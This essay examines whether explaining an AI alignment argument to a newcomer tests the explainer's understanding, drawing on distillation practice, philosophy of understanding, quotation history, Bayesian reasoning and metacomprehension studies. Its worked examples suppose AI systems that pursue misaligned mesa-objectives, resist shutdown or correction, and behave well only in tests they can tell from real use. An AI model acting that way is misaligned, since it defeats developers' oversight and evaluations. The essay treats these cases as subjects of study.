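# Explaining an alignment argument to a newcomer as a test of one's own understanding

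## What the exercise is and why alignment researchers use it

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. Much of this work is experimental. Researchers train models, test them and measure what changes. Conceptual alignment researchers instead ask what words such as "goal", "agent" or "corrigible" mean when applied to machines, and which arguments about future AI systems are sound. They mostly lack experiments that would correct their mistakes.

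People who want to learn alignment research are often advised to take an argument the field already knows, explain it in their own words to a newcomer, and note where they get stuck. A newcomer is anyone who does not know the argument, whether a layperson or a professor of chemistry. The advice assumes that explainers get stuck on what they have not understood, and that a smooth explanation is a sign of understanding. Both assumptions are open to doubt, especially the second.

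### Two arguments to practise on

Two standard arguments make good practice material, because each is short to state and hard to defend in detail.

The mesa-optimization argument starts with training, in which an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts a model to score better on some measure, called the base objective. This procedure may produce a mesa-optimizer, a model that itself searches for actions that score well on an objective of its own. That objective might not match the base objective, even if both favoured the same behaviour throughout training, so the model could competently pursue the wrong goal once circumstances change.

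An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it, change it or shut it down, and does not resist or manipulate them. A system pursuing almost any goal will achieve less of it if people switch the system off or give it a different goal, so a capable system has a reason to prevent both. Designers therefore cannot expect a system to become corrigible just by becoming more capable, and have to find a way to build corrigibility in.

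A newcomer can follow either argument in a minute. But when they ask what "searches" means for a large array of numbers, or why a system built to help people would mind being switched off, the explainer has to go beyond those few sentences.

### Three ways of doing it

In the simplest form of the exercise, the learner puts away every source and writes out the argument on a blank page, from premises to conclusion, using what she actually believes. No one interrupts her, so she has to notice the gaps herself. She has found one when she can't write the next step, or can only write "most researchers think" where she should give a reason.

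Explaining an argument aloud, unlike writing it down, lets the listener interrupt. A writer can avoid an unclear step without noticing, but a listener who gets confused there will often ask about it. He may also just nod politely, in which case the explainer doesn't find out that he was confused.

Publishing a distillation takes longest. In alignment, distillation means rewriting existing research to make it easier to understand. (In machine learning, the word also refers to an unrelated technique, training one model on another's outputs.) The distiller usually works with the source open and can borrow its phrasing when she can't find her own, so this form is easier to pass than the blank page. But her readers include people who know the subject and have no reason to withhold criticism.

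An exchange on an online forum shows how that can go. One writer argued that AI is dangerous because anything that is smarter than any human, pursues goals, learns from experience and can be copied cheaply will leave people with as little say over their future as dogs or chimpanzees have over theirs. The writer found nothing deep or confusing in this argument and could usually explain it to anyone with a rough grasp of evolutionary biology or colonial history. One reader objected that the analogy is weaker than it seems because people, unlike dogs, can understand at least in simplified form what is good for them over the long term. Another thought the last three conditions were enough without the first. The writer's own defence conceded much the same, since it held that an AI no smarter than a Nobel-level researcher would already outcompete people if it worked for a dollar an hour and could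 be copied at will. The writer had explained the argument fluently but included a first premise that it did not need.

In this exercise, a break is any point where the explainer cannot supply the next reason, cannot invent an example that is not in the source, slides between two senses of a word, or has to appeal to someone's authority. Breaks have different causes. The explainer may have missed a step in the original. The original may lack the step, and people who read in order to teach sometimes discover that the source is wrong, which is a research result. Or the explainer may understand the idea reasonably well but lack the words for it. In *Call For Distillers*, Wentworth (2022) describes a post he published about two months after working out the rough mathematics, because explaining it decently took that much work. He was still unhappy with the explanation and had not yet written a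 good account of why the result was interesting. An outsider cannot easily tell whether that last gap was in the writing or in the understanding.

### Why conceptual work invites it

A chemist can do useful work for years without being able to explain from first principles why chemistry matters. The field is mature, its open questions are fairly clear, and she can find out by experiment when she is wrong about a reaction.

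Conceptual alignment research offers little of that correction. Someone who misunderstands why a trained model might acquire its own objective can keep using the word "mesa-optimizer" in seminars, choose a project based on the misunderstanding, and finish the project without meeting a result that contradicts it. Colleagues may share the misunderstanding. Explaining the argument to a newcomer takes little effort and can stand in for the missing experiment, since it at least gives the misunderstanding a chance to show.

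The exercise also resembles alignment research. Much conceptual research aims at deconfusion, which means making a muddled question clear enough to reason about without contradiction. "Will the AI want to survive?" is muddled because "want" could refer to how the system behaves, what it computes or something it feels. Replacing it with "Would switching the system off lower its score on the objective it pursues?" is a small piece of deconfusion, and anyone who answers a newcomer's questions about corrigibility will end up trying to make similar replacements.

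For this reason, some people in the field resist treating distillation as separate from research. Both involve reading something confusing and gradually becoming less confused. On one view, the best-known account of mesa-optimization was a distillation, because it set down ideas that many alignment researchers already used. A learner who distilled its opening part found each sentence dense on first reading and the whole much easier months later. The learner may have come to understand the text, or may only have grown used to it.

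Familiarity makes the exercise a weaker test of understanding. An explainer has an inherited framing when she adopts a source's concepts, analogies and starting assumptions without examining them. For example, a learner might explain mesa-optimization by comparing training with natural selection because that is how she first learned it. She may never get stuck, since her listeners know about natural selection and accept the comparison as readily as she did.

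Critics inherit framings too. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, Sempere (2023) explained why he does not regard an AI catastrophe as close to certain, then listed weaknesses in his own document. He was largely reacting to his "imperfectly digested understanding" of a worldview that circulated in one cluster of organisations and forums between 2016 and 2019, and that perhaps nobody still holds. He also noted the danger that putting thoughts into words leads to rationalization. A person who writes to find out what she thinks can end up collecting reasons for whatever she wrote first.

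### What one observer heard from 75 fellows

The bluntest recent recommendation of the exercise, from 2026, came out of its author's one-to-one conversations with roughly 75 fellows of ERA, IAPS, GovAI, LASR and Pivotal. These short programmes bring people into research on AI safety or AI governance (the policies and institutions that might control the technology). Some conversations were about careers, some were about the fellow's research, and some were casual. A portion of them drifted towards very large questions, such as how hard alignment is.

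The author came away believing that a large fraction of researchers in such fellowships could not reconstruct the case for AI risk. They could not walk someone through even one threat model (a step-by-step account of how AI leads to catastrophe), predict what a leading alignment researcher would think about a new question, or write down their own threat model and mark where they were confused or deferring to others.

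This is the author's impression, and the author reports no set task, scoring or count of who failed. Most of the sample were governance fellows, and the author was less confident about the claim for technical researchers, having met fewer of them. The author also fit the description and admitted to some projection. An informal sample like this can establish that a well-placed observer kept running into the problem, but not what percentage of people have it.

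The proposed explanation is about incentives, and it is plausible whatever the true share is. A fellowship lasts eight to twelve weeks, barely long enough to start a project. The mentor usually has a research agenda, and a fellow who spends three weeks questioning its premises looks like a poor mentee. A finished paper is also easier to show future employers than a more nuanced sense of when alignment is hard. And it is embarrassing to tell a peer in a selective programme on AI risk that you do not know why superintelligent AI would be dangerous, so the most confused are the least likely to speak up. If that is right, asking people whether they understand the argument will miss many who do not, but asking them to explain it might identify some of them.

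The author recommends three things:

- Open a blank document and write an argument for why AI poses an existential risk (a threat of human extinction or something comparably bad), without consulting references. The places where the writer gets stuck are assumptions that she had been taking on trust, and she can then go and investigate them.
- Choose a senior researcher with a large body of public writing and read it closely for perhaps five hours a week, with a running list of questions, until one can predict what that person would say about something new and why.
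- Aim, by the end of the fellowship, to explain at least one threat model to a smart person outside the field, as a story about mechanisms with no appeal to who believes it.

Learning to predict a researcher's answers differs somewhat from the other advice. A fellow could become good at it without ever questioning the researcher's framing, although predicting answers to new questions requires more than remembering old ones.

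The author also grants a serious objection, that the best way to understand the problem may be to do a lot of research with good mentors, running experiments and hitting dead ends. Many researchers developed their best intuitions that way, and a fellowship that presses people for output is probably better than one that produces thirty deeply confused people and no papers. In the end, the author asks only for more balance. The objection seems strongest where experiments can expose a bad idea. In purely conceptual work, a researcher can be at a dead end for a long time before anyone notices, so practice alone is a less reliable way to learn.

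### Helping the reader and testing the writer

The same author sends fellows to *Learning By Writing* (Karnofsky, 2022), an essay by a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky says he organises his learning around writing and reads to support the writing. He picks a claim that would be important if true, reads the most prominent one to three pieces about it or talks it over a little, and then writes down and defends a hypothesis long before he is qualified to have one. He lists its weaknesses, chooses a subquestion to read about, and revises the claim or changes sides. He repeats these steps many times before asking others for criticism.

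Karnofsky's worked example is the claim that human history is a story of life getting steadily better. He first defended it, then tried arguing the reverse, that hunter-gatherers got some important things right that later societies still have not recovered. He now thinks both versions are wrong. The essay is relevant here because he complains near the end that after reading, he constantly feels he knows what he thinks and how to say it, but notices as soon as he starts writing that he does not.

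That is one person's experience of forming opinions in general, and he does not offer it as a way of learning alignment. His procedure also lets him switch sides, a protection that explaining a known argument usually lacks. A learner who sets out to explain why corrigibility is hard has already fixed her conclusion, so the pull towards rationalization that Sempere worried about is stronger.

Wentworth, by contrast, argued that the field needs people who specialise in explaining, or distilling, research, because many technical alignment researchers write up their results badly and writing takes time even from those who do it well. Some distillers would work independently on published research, as Rob Miles does in his YouTube videos. Others would work closely with a researcher or small team, as Mark Xu had done with Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano. Wentworth asks a lot of distillers, who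 must invent new examples while reading a mathematical argument, extract its core intuitive story, and do most of the work of bridging the gap between researcher and reader. He lists benefits to readers and to the researchers whose work is explained, but not the benefit of discovering one's own confusion. He does, however, approve of Xu's apparent plan to distil first and do technical research later. *Another call for EA distillers*, a follow-up from the same year, extended the idea to the effective altruism community, whose members had more to read than they could keep up with.

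Learners still took Wentworth's *Call For Distillers* as advice about learning. Under a copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, a chemistry student new to technical AI hoped that distilling would speed up their own learning while also doing some good. Another respondent had spent their first few months in the field writing unoriginal teaching material and found it a great way to learn. They suspected that writing a later project had taught them more than reading it would teach anyone else. The contests and courses that followed produced uneven work. They included a six-week practicum, which *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* introduced in September 2022.

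Teaching a reader and testing the writer's understanding call for different texts. A reader wants a clear and correct explanation, and does not care whether its best example came from the writer or from the original paper. But a borrowed example may spoil the test if the writer used it where her own understanding ran out. A halting page written from memory can show her what to study next, though it is of little use to a reader. Someone who wants both benefits probably needs to write two documents, first a rough one with the sources closed, and then one for publication after fixing the problems the first revealed.

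## What explaining an argument can show about understanding it

Understanding an argument involves several abilities, and an explanation shows some of them much better than others. A learner who writes out an argument from memory might recite the reasoning perfectly but have no idea whether it applies to a system built differently.

### Five things a person can do with an argument

Here is a short argument about testing AI systems. A system with harmful goals would achieve more if people put it to use, which they will do only if it behaves well in tests. If the system can work this out, and can tell a test from real use, it will behave well in tests. A harmless system will also behave well in tests, so good behaviour in them is weak evidence that a system is harmless.

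The least a learner can do is repeat this. She needs a good memory and no knowledge of AI.

She can also restate the argument. She might say that a dangerous system has as much reason as a safe one to behave well during a trial, so good behaviour there should not reassure anyone very much. To do this she has to know roughly what the sentences mean, although she could do much of it by swapping in synonyms one sentence at a time.

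Rebuilding an argument is harder than reciting it. Suppose a friend gives her only the conclusion and asks why anyone would believe it, so she has to find the premises herself. She will probably think of the motive first, since a harmful system gains by passing the test. She may forget the premise that the system can tell tests from real use, and then notice that without it the system might misbehave during a test by mistake. Someone reciting the argument would have no reason to notice this.

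Someone who understands the argument can apply it to a case she has not met before. Suppose developers secretly test a system by giving it copies of real work that it cannot distinguish from the originals. Good behaviour should count for more in this test, because the system cannot save its bad behaviour for when it is not being tested. If she answers that tests never show anything, she has memorised a claim without understanding the reasoning. The same reasoning applies to a restaurant that learns the date of its hygiene inspection in advance.

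She can also judge whether the argument holds. She might object that a system has no motive to pass unless its goals extend beyond the test, and that training may not produce such goals. She might point out that tests still catch harmful systems that are too weak to keep pretending to be safe. Or she might accept the argument for only some systems, since some are better than others at recognising tests.

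The five abilities don't strictly build on one another. A sharp outsider may spot the missing premise in an argument she has just heard and couldn't repeat the next day. Still, someone who can rebuild, apply and judge an argument can usually restate it, but many people who can restate an argument can't do the other three. An uninterrupted explanation to a newcomer mostly shows that the explainer can repeat and restate the argument. Whether an explanation shows more than that depends on what the explainer chooses to add and what the listener thinks to ask.

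### Having a reason under control

In a standard philosophical example, a small child's house burns down, and her father tells her that faulty wiring caused the fire. She believes him, he is right, and he is a trustworthy source, so she arguably knows why the house burned down. Most philosophers who discuss such cases deny that she understands why. She could not say how faulty wiring starts a fire, whether the neighbours should worry about theirs, or what an electrician might have done to prevent the fire.

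The philosopher Alison Hills has given an influential account of what the child lacks. To understand why something is so, a person must correctly believe that it is so because of something else, and must also grasp how the two are related. Hills describes this grasp as having the relationship "under your control". It is a kind of practical know-how that the person can use when she chooses. She can give the explanation herself, apply the reason to a new case, and work out what would have to change for the outcome to be different.

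Smith (2014), in *Explanation, understanding, and control*, proposes something similar. On his account, a person who understands why something happened has a successful explanation in mind and can use it to form rational intentions across a range of conceivable conditions. The father who understands the wiring can use the explanation to decide not to run a heater from an old socket, but the child, who has the same explanation, cannot use it to make any decisions.

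Both accounts hold that having an explanation is not enough for understanding. According to Khalifa, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences*, virtually all philosophers agree that someone can have an accurate explanation without understanding it, for instance by learning it by rote, and they widely attribute this to a lack of inferential ability. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding involves a special kind of ability or the child simply needs more knowledge, such as how a short circuit heats a wire. The disagreement matters little for someone testing a learner, because on either view they can check understanding by asking further questions.

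Ethics closely parallels conceptual alignment research. In both, a person can take the right answer from someone wiser, be unable to defend it, and never face an experiment that reveals her lack of understanding. Dishaw (2024) notes in *The Object of Moral Understanding* that most recent writers on moral understanding, including Hills, treat it as a kind of understanding why.

Hills's account fits rebuilding and applying well but judging less well, because nobody can understand why something is so unless it is so. If AI systems will not resist being switched off, nobody can understand why they will. (Whether all understanding requires truth in this way is disputed.) Many alignment arguments have contested conclusions, so a learner has to see how the premises are supposed to support the conclusion and, separately, check whether the premises are true. Someone who has done only the first can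 explain the argument very well and still be wrong about whether its conclusion is true.

### Regenerating an idea after deleting it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, proposed a stricter standard for one's own beliefs. In *Truly Part Of You* (2007), he recommends asking whether you could regenerate any given piece of knowledge if someone deleted it from your mind.

Yudkowsky likens the question to a test from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who had criticised AI programs that stored "happiness is a state of mind" as a link between two tokens, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. McDermott advised programmers to replace a label with a meaningless one such as G1073 and see whether they still admired their program. Once the English words are gone, nothing in the program lets anyone recover them. Yudkowsky thinks that people store beliefs like this too. Someone who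 accepts a physicist's word that light is waves may have acquired only a link between two words. If the physicist had told her instead that light is made of little curvy things, she would expect the same things to happen, and if she forgot the fact, she would have to ask the physicist again.

An explainer can apply McDermott's trick to the alignment argument about testing by replacing "goal" with "G7". The claim becomes that a system with a harmful G7 behaves well in tests. A listener will ask what a G7 is, and the explainer then has to say what a system with one does differently, perhaps that it picks whichever actions lead to a certain result, even when the usual route is blocked. If she can't, she was relying on the listener's everyday idea of a goal, and perhaps on her own.

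The essay's most useful idea is that the more knowledge you imagine losing, the stricter the test of your understanding. Yudkowsky thinks he could prove the Pythagorean theorem again if he lost every proof of it. He is less sure that he would notice the theorem if he lost that too, though he expects he could work out the hypotenuse if someone gave him a right triangle with sides of 3 and 4 and told him the length could be calculated. He leaves open whether he could reinvent the notion of proof.

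A learner can imagine forgetting the argument about testing to similar degrees. She might forget the wording but remember the premises, or forget the premises but remember the conclusion. In the most extreme case, she has never heard the argument and reads a developer's report that a new system has passed every test. She would then have to think of asking whether a harmful system would have passed them too. Thinking of that question unprompted is much closer to research than anything in an ordinary explanation.

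Yudkowsky also gives a practical reason to understand a procedure rather than just memorise it, which is that someone who has only memorised it may not know what to do when something goes wrong. In his example, a shepherd keeps count of his sheep with a bucket of pebbles. He adds one for each sheep that goes out to graze and removes one for each that comes back. An apprentice who has only memorised these steps can repeat them perfectly, but does not know what to do after accidentally dropping in an extra pebble.

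Readers of *Truly Part Of You* found limits to the test. One pointed out that nobody can derive the foreign word for "desk", so failing to regenerate something may only mean that it was arbitrary. The term "mesa-optimizer" is also arbitrary, and forgetting it doesn't show a lack of understanding. Another reader had taught himself mathematics from algebra to calculus. Once he understood the proofs he could always solve the problems, but each time he felt that he would never have invented the proof himself. He fails the standard of deep deletion, but he could clearly do a lot with what he knew. A third set out to solve a polynomial equation from scratch for a daughter and arrived at the quadratic formula without having seen where the work was going, but could not tell how much faint memories had guided it.

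That last difficulty affects any attempt to run the test in practice, because people can't forget things at will. A learner who closes her books and rebuilds an argument may be reasoning or slowly remembering, and the two can feel the same to her.

### Where the maxim came from

A cruder but far better known standard is that if you can't explain something simply, you don't understand it. People usually credit this to Albert Einstein. WIST, a website that collects quotations and checks their origins, found no source for it in Einstein's work and notes that others credit Richard Feynman. In one variant, the test is whether you can explain it to your grandmother. A 2007 book of quotations also credits that version to Einstein, but Today in Science History's *Grandmother Quotes* lists it as a misquotation.

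The closest thing to a source is a conversation that Ronald Clark reports in his 1972 biography of Einstein. On a platform at the Gare du Nord in Paris, Einstein told the physicist Louis de Broglie that physical theories, leaving aside their mathematics, ought to be describable so simply that even a child could understand them. Clark linked the remark with Ernest Rutherford, who used to say that it should be possible to explain the laws of physics to a barmaid. Garson O'Toole, who runs the website Quote Investigator, looked for the origin of the barmaid saying. The earliest appearance that O'Toole (2019) gives in *An alleged scientific discovery has no merit unless it can be explained* is in a memoir of Einstein from 1955, almost two decades after Rutherford's death, which called it a popular principle attributed to Rutherford.

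An older version came from mathematics. In 1900 David Hilbert told a congress in Paris that, according to "an old French mathematician", a theory is complete only when you can explain it to the first man you meet on the street. O'Toole (2021), in *A theory is not complete until you can explain it*, finds the earliest version in a letter of 25 February 1825 from the French mathematician Joseph Gergonne to the astronomer Adolphe Quetelet. Another post with the same title credits the historians June Barrow-Green and Reinhard Siegmund-Schultze with identifying Gergonne in 2016 as the mathematician Hilbert quoted.

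The older sayings make different claims from the maxim. Gergonne and Hilbert were describing a finished theory. Rutherford, if he said it, was talking about the merit of a discovery, and Einstein about what physical theories ought to be like. None of them claimed that someone who can't explain something in simple terms doesn't understand it. A theory can be hard to explain because it is unfinished, even if the people working on it understand it as well as anyone could.

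### Feynman's freshman lecture

The best evidence for the maxim is a first-hand story about Feynman. The physicist David Goodstein, his colleague at the California Institute of Technology, once asked him to explain why particles with spin one-half, such as electrons, obey Fermi-Dirac statistics, the rules that forbid two identical particles from occupying the same state. Feynman promised to prepare a freshman lecture on it. According to Goodstein (1989) in *Richard P. Feynman, Teacher*, Feynman came back a few days later, admitted that he couldn't reduce it to that level, and said, "That means we really don't understand it."

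Feynman had helped to prove the result. A San José State University page on the theorem credits him with two 1949 articles in *Physical Review*, in which he found that assigning the wrong statistics to a type of particle produced probabilities greater than one. So he could repeat, restate and derive the result, but he lacked an explanation that did without the advanced machinery. He also said "we", because he was describing the state of physics, which puts him closer to Hilbert than to the maxim. The strength of his verdict is uncertain too, since in a version printed in 1996 he says, more mildly, that we "don't really" understand it.

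Goodstein writes that Feynman judged whether something was really understood by whether it could be explained to beginners. This may have been a good standard for him, because he specialized in reformulating physics at that level and was unlikely to fail for lack of teaching skill. A learner who has never taught can't conclude from a failed explanation that they don't understand the argument, because they may just lack that skill.

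Even Feynman may not always have known when his explanations failed. Between 1961 and 1963 he lectured on introductory physics to a class of nearly 200 undergraduates. Gerry Neugebauer, who set the homework, remembered that many students feared the course and that their attendance dropped alarmingly over time. Faculty and graduate students took the empty seats, so the room stayed full and Feynman may never have noticed. Years later, former students told Goodstein that the course had been the experience of a lifetime, but Goodstein himself concluded that the explanations were really for Feynman's colleagues. The published lectures became classics, and Feynman clearly understood freshman physics even though his lectures failed with freshmen.

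### Failing without misunderstanding

Some people understand a subject but teach it badly. In a comment on Physics and Physicists' *Simple Physics* (2016), a blog post critical of the maxim, one reader defended it by citing Paul Dirac, a founder of quantum mechanics. The reader granted that Dirac was not very good at explaining physics, but believed that he could trace everything back to simple postulates and could have explained it with enough time and effort. This defence preserves the maxim but makes it a weaker test. If failing to explain something counts against a person's understanding only after unlimited effort, an ordinary failure in a seminar shows very little, because the explainer can always say that she didn't try hard enough.

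A person may also fail to explain something because her skill is tacit. Native English speakers say "big red car" rather than "red big car", though most can't state the rule. Similarly, an experienced alignment researcher may correctly predict how a proposal will go wrong before she can say why. In a field where experiments are rare, her colleagues can't easily tell this skill from misplaced confidence, so it is still reasonable for them to ask for an explanation. But her failure to give one doesn't show whether she has the skill or is overconfident.

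Inferential distance is the number of reasoning steps between what a listener already accepts and what the explainer wants to convey. Someone who works in software testing needs perhaps three steps to follow the argument about testing AI systems. Someone who assumes that programmers write out an AI system's behaviour line by line needs many more, because they must first learn, among other things, that developers train the system on data, that training adjusts a huge array of numbers, and that nobody can simply read the system's goals off those numbers.

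The more new steps an explanation has, the more likely a listener is to get lost. Suppose, for illustration, that he follows each step with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. He will follow all of a three-step explanation 73% of the time and all of a ten-step explanation 35% of the time, even if the explainer understands both equally well. If she treats his blank look as a sign of her own confusion, she may go back and study something she already understands.

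### Passing without understanding

Explaining research simply is easier than the maxim suggests. A contributor to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Professor, Can You Take Us Through Your Theory in Layman's Terms* (2020) maintains that no research is too complicated for plain language. She asks researchers to imagine describing their work to the Queen, or to a relative while peeling vegetables. She has put such questions to hundreds of researchers and has never found one who could not explain the work in terms she could understand.

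That everybody passed is encouraging for people who write for the public, but it is a problem for using simple explanation as a test, because a test that everybody passes can't separate those who understand from those who don't. Researchers presumably understand most of their own work, so perhaps they all deserved to pass. But the standard was whether the listener could understand the explanation, and a relative without expertise in the subject can't check whether the simple version is true.

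Someone who misunderstands an argument can still satisfy a newcomer by repeating a good source, borrowing a vivid analogy, or leaving out the difficult step, which often makes an explanation clearer. For example, she might explain the argument about testing AI systems by saying that burglars behave themselves when the police are watching. Even if the newcomer accepts this, he can't tell whether she understands that the argument is about what a test can reveal or thinks it proves that AI systems are like burglars.

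### What a pass and a failure are worth

Explaining an argument is a test of understanding that can be assessed like a medical test. It can pass people who don't understand the argument or fail people who do, and the value of a result depends on how often each error happens. The numbers that follow are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

Suppose that 60% of the people who explain an argument understand it. Of those who understand it, 90% give a convincing explanation, and so do 60% of those who don't. Out of 100 explainers, 54 of the 60 who understand the argument and 24 of the 40 who don't are convincing. Since 54 of these 78 understand the argument, a convincing explanation raises the probability that the explainer understands it only from 60% to 69%. Of the 22 who are unconvincing, 16 misunderstand the argument, so an unconvincing explanation raises the probability of misunderstanding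 from 40% to 73%.

The general rule multiplies the odds before the test by the ratio of the two pass rates. With $U$ for "she understands":

$$\frac{P(U \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{not } U \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(U)}{P(\text{not } U)} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid U)}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not } U)}$$

A pass is only weak evidence of understanding, with a ratio of 90 to 60, or 1.5, while a failure is stronger evidence of misunderstanding, with a ratio of 40 to 10, or 4. This is a reason to use the places where a learner gets stuck to decide what to study, and to put little weight on the places where she does not.

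In a harder version of the exercise, 80% of those who understand the argument pass, and only 15% of the rest do. A pass then raises the probability of understanding to 89%. A failure is about as informative as before, because the harder version also fails more people who understand (12 in every 100 explainers, up from 6). In a third version, a distant listener follows 35% of the explainers who understand and 20% of those who don't.

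| Invented version of the exercise | Pass rate if she understands | Pass rate if she misunderstands | Chance she understands after a pass | Chance she misunderstands after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary explanation | 90% | 60% | 69% | 73% |
| Harder version | 80% | 15% | 89% | 74% |
| Very distant listener | 35% | 20% | 72% | 45% |

With the distant listener, a failure raises the probability of misunderstanding only from 40% to 45%. So although a failure is usually stronger evidence than a pass, this depends on the listener being able to follow a good explanation.

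The result also depends on what share of explainers understand the argument to begin with. If only 30% do, a convincing ordinary explanation raises the probability that the explainer understands it to 39%, so the explainer is still more likely to misunderstand it than not. This could easily be the case for a famous argument that many people have read about but few have worked through.

Two independent passes of the ordinary kind would raise the original 60% to 77%. Giving the same rehearsed explanation to a second, similar listener helps less because the two tests are not independent. Whatever let the learner pass with the first listener will probably let her pass with the second.

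Experiments on explainers could measure how often people who misunderstand something still explain it convincingly. The rate surely varies with the task.

### Questions that a misunderstanding would get wrong

To make people who misunderstand an argument less likely to pass, a questioner needs to know how they misunderstand it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues stated this condition formally in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). They wanted to know when a test designed for people is also valid for large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

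They start from the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as every candidate haiku and every candidate definition of a haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function $f$ that marks each string as valid or invalid, and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. People misinterpret concepts in a few structured ways, though endless misinterpretations are possible in principle. For example, someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get all her haikus wrong in the same way. $F_h$ is the set of interpretations that humans actually hold.

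A keystone set is a minimal set of questions $S$ such that any interpretation in $F_h$ that agrees with $f^*$ on every question in $S$ must be $f^*$. Anyone with a human misconception therefore gets at least one of these questions wrong. In the example with invented numbers above, this would cut the pass rate among those who misunderstand to zero, so a pass would be conclusive.

The guarantee holds only for the misconceptions in $F_h$. If language models can misinterpret a concept in ways that people do not, a model may answer every question in the keystone set correctly and still misunderstand the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of the Potemkin legend.

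For example, two learners could give the same smooth explanation of the argument about testing but misunderstand it in different ways. One thinks it proves that tests are worthless, and the other thinks it proves that a system which passes is probably harmful. If asked whether developers should worry about a system that sabotages a test, the first learner says no, which is wrong because a harmless system would rarely do that. If asked whether a clean result should make developers more worried than they were before, the second says yes, although the argument implies only that they should not be much reassured. These two questions form a keystone set if nobody holds any other misconception. But a third learner, who believes that the argument applies only to conscious machines, would get both right.

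To see whether language models show this pattern, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven of them to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as the haiku, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models then had to use each concept by classifying examples as genuine or not, generating an example under set constraints, and editing an example so that it did or did not fit the concept.

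The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the generating tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. In the classification tasks, the models misclassified about 27.5% of the examples. The reported failure rate of 0.55 is double the raw figure, scaled so that guessing would score 1. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly and correctly, filled in a line that did not rhyme, and then, when asked, said that the line did not rhyme.

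A model might fail like this because it applies a wrong rule consistently, or because it applies no stable rule. In a test to separate these possibilities, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a fresh query, classified what it had produced. If a model applied a wrong rule consistently, its two answers would agree. The two answers conflicted in about 11% of cases overall, 32% for GPT-4o and below 2% for o3-mini (again undoing the doubling). People explaining an argument do something comparable when they shift between two senses of a word.

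The experiment has weaknesses. The researchers graded the definitions themselves. They gave no human group the same tasks, and they support their claim that people would not make these errors only with selected examples. Some of the generation tasks required much more than understanding the concept, for instance an illustration of two biases that also avoided a third, so a model could fail for unrelated reasons. The definition of potemkin understanding is also very strict. A single wrong answer anywhere is enough to show that an interpretation is not $f^*$, so an expert who miscounts syllables once would fail.

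A single correct definition is also a weak keystone, and the authors acknowledge that people might want to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times before crediting her with understanding it. When they simulated stricter keystone sets that required correct classifications as well as the definition, success on the set predicted further success only modestly better. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier and have been replaced by much stronger ones, so the failure rates are no guide to current systems.

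The formal point does not depend on those rates, but applying it to people is an analogy. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands haikus. That may be true, but the same assumption is doubtful for a famous argument, because philosophers widely accept that people can learn explanations by rote. A learner who has read ten summaries of the same argument has had plenty of practice at explaining it in the standard way and perhaps none at using it. In that respect she is more like the language models than like a student taking an exam. Anyone who wants to test her has to guess what she might have misunderstood and ask about it, and a questioner who shares her misconception will not think to ask.

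## Experiments on whether explaining exposes gaps

Psychologists have run many experiments in which people explain something they have just studied. Most measure how much people learn by explaining. Fewer measure whether explaining helps people tell what they understand from what they don't, which is what the alignment exercise depends on. A learner might know more about corrigibility after explaining it but be no better at saying which parts she has wrong, or she might learn nothing new about it but find out what to read next.

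### Measuring whether people know what they don't know

Monitoring accuracy is how closely a learner's ratings of her own understanding match her later test results. In the usual experiment, people read several short texts, rate how well they understood each one, and then take a test on each. Researchers check whether each person scored higher on the texts she rated higher. A common measure, gamma, compares the texts in pairs:

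$$G = \frac{N_c - N_d}{N_c + N_d}$$

Here $N_c$ is the number of pairs in which the text with the higher rating also has the higher score, and $N_d$ is the number in which it has the lower score. Five texts make ten pairs, so a reader who orders seven pairs correctly and three incorrectly has a gamma of 0.4. A reader who orders every pair correctly has a gamma of 1, and one who guesses averages 0.

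Gamma does not depend on how confident a reader is overall. A reader who overestimates every score by 30 points can still have a gamma of 1. It is a suitable measure here because a learner deciding what to study next mainly needs to know which parts she understands worst.

Readers are bad at judging which texts they have understood better. Griffin, Wiley and Thiede (2019), in *The Effects of Comprehension-Test Expectancies on Metacomprehension Accuracy*, put the typical average correlation between readers' judgments and their test scores at about 0.27. As a gamma correlation, that means readers put roughly 64 in 100 pairs of texts in the right order, compared with 50 by guessing.

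Their explanation is that people can't observe their own understanding directly and have to infer it from clues. Some clues, such as the length of the text or how familiar the topic is, have little to do with what happened during reading. Others come from the reading but are poor evidence of understanding. A reader can remember the exact words of a text, the meaning of its separate sentences, or the situation it describes, including causes and consequences that the text leaves unstated. She must grasp the situation to apply the text to a new case, but readers tend to judge their comprehension by how much they remember.

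Pictures can also mislead readers about how well they understand a text. In *Benefits from sketching for improving comprehension monitoring from illustrated texts*, Wiley, George and Griffin (2025) gave people geoscience texts and found that they judged their own comprehension particularly poorly when only some of the topics had illustrations, and better when they made their own sketches. A memorable analogy in an alignment argument might have the same effect as an illustration, although the experiment didn't test analogies.

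### Explaining after reading

In Fukaya (2013), college students read five texts. One group explained the texts, a second expected to explain them later but never had to, and a comparison group did neither. All the students then rated their comprehension of each text and took tests on the texts. In both of Fukaya's studies, the group that explained judged its comprehension more accurately than the other two. *Learning by writing explanations* (Lachner, Jacob and Hoogerheide, 2021) reports that the students explained to a fictitious student.

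Intending to explain was therefore not enough. Someone who reads about corrigibility planning to explain it to a friend, but never does, probably knows no more about her gaps than if she had simply read. This result is the most direct experimental support for the exercise, but it is limited, because five texts give a very imprecise gamma for any one student and few researchers have run comparable experiments on explaining to someone else.

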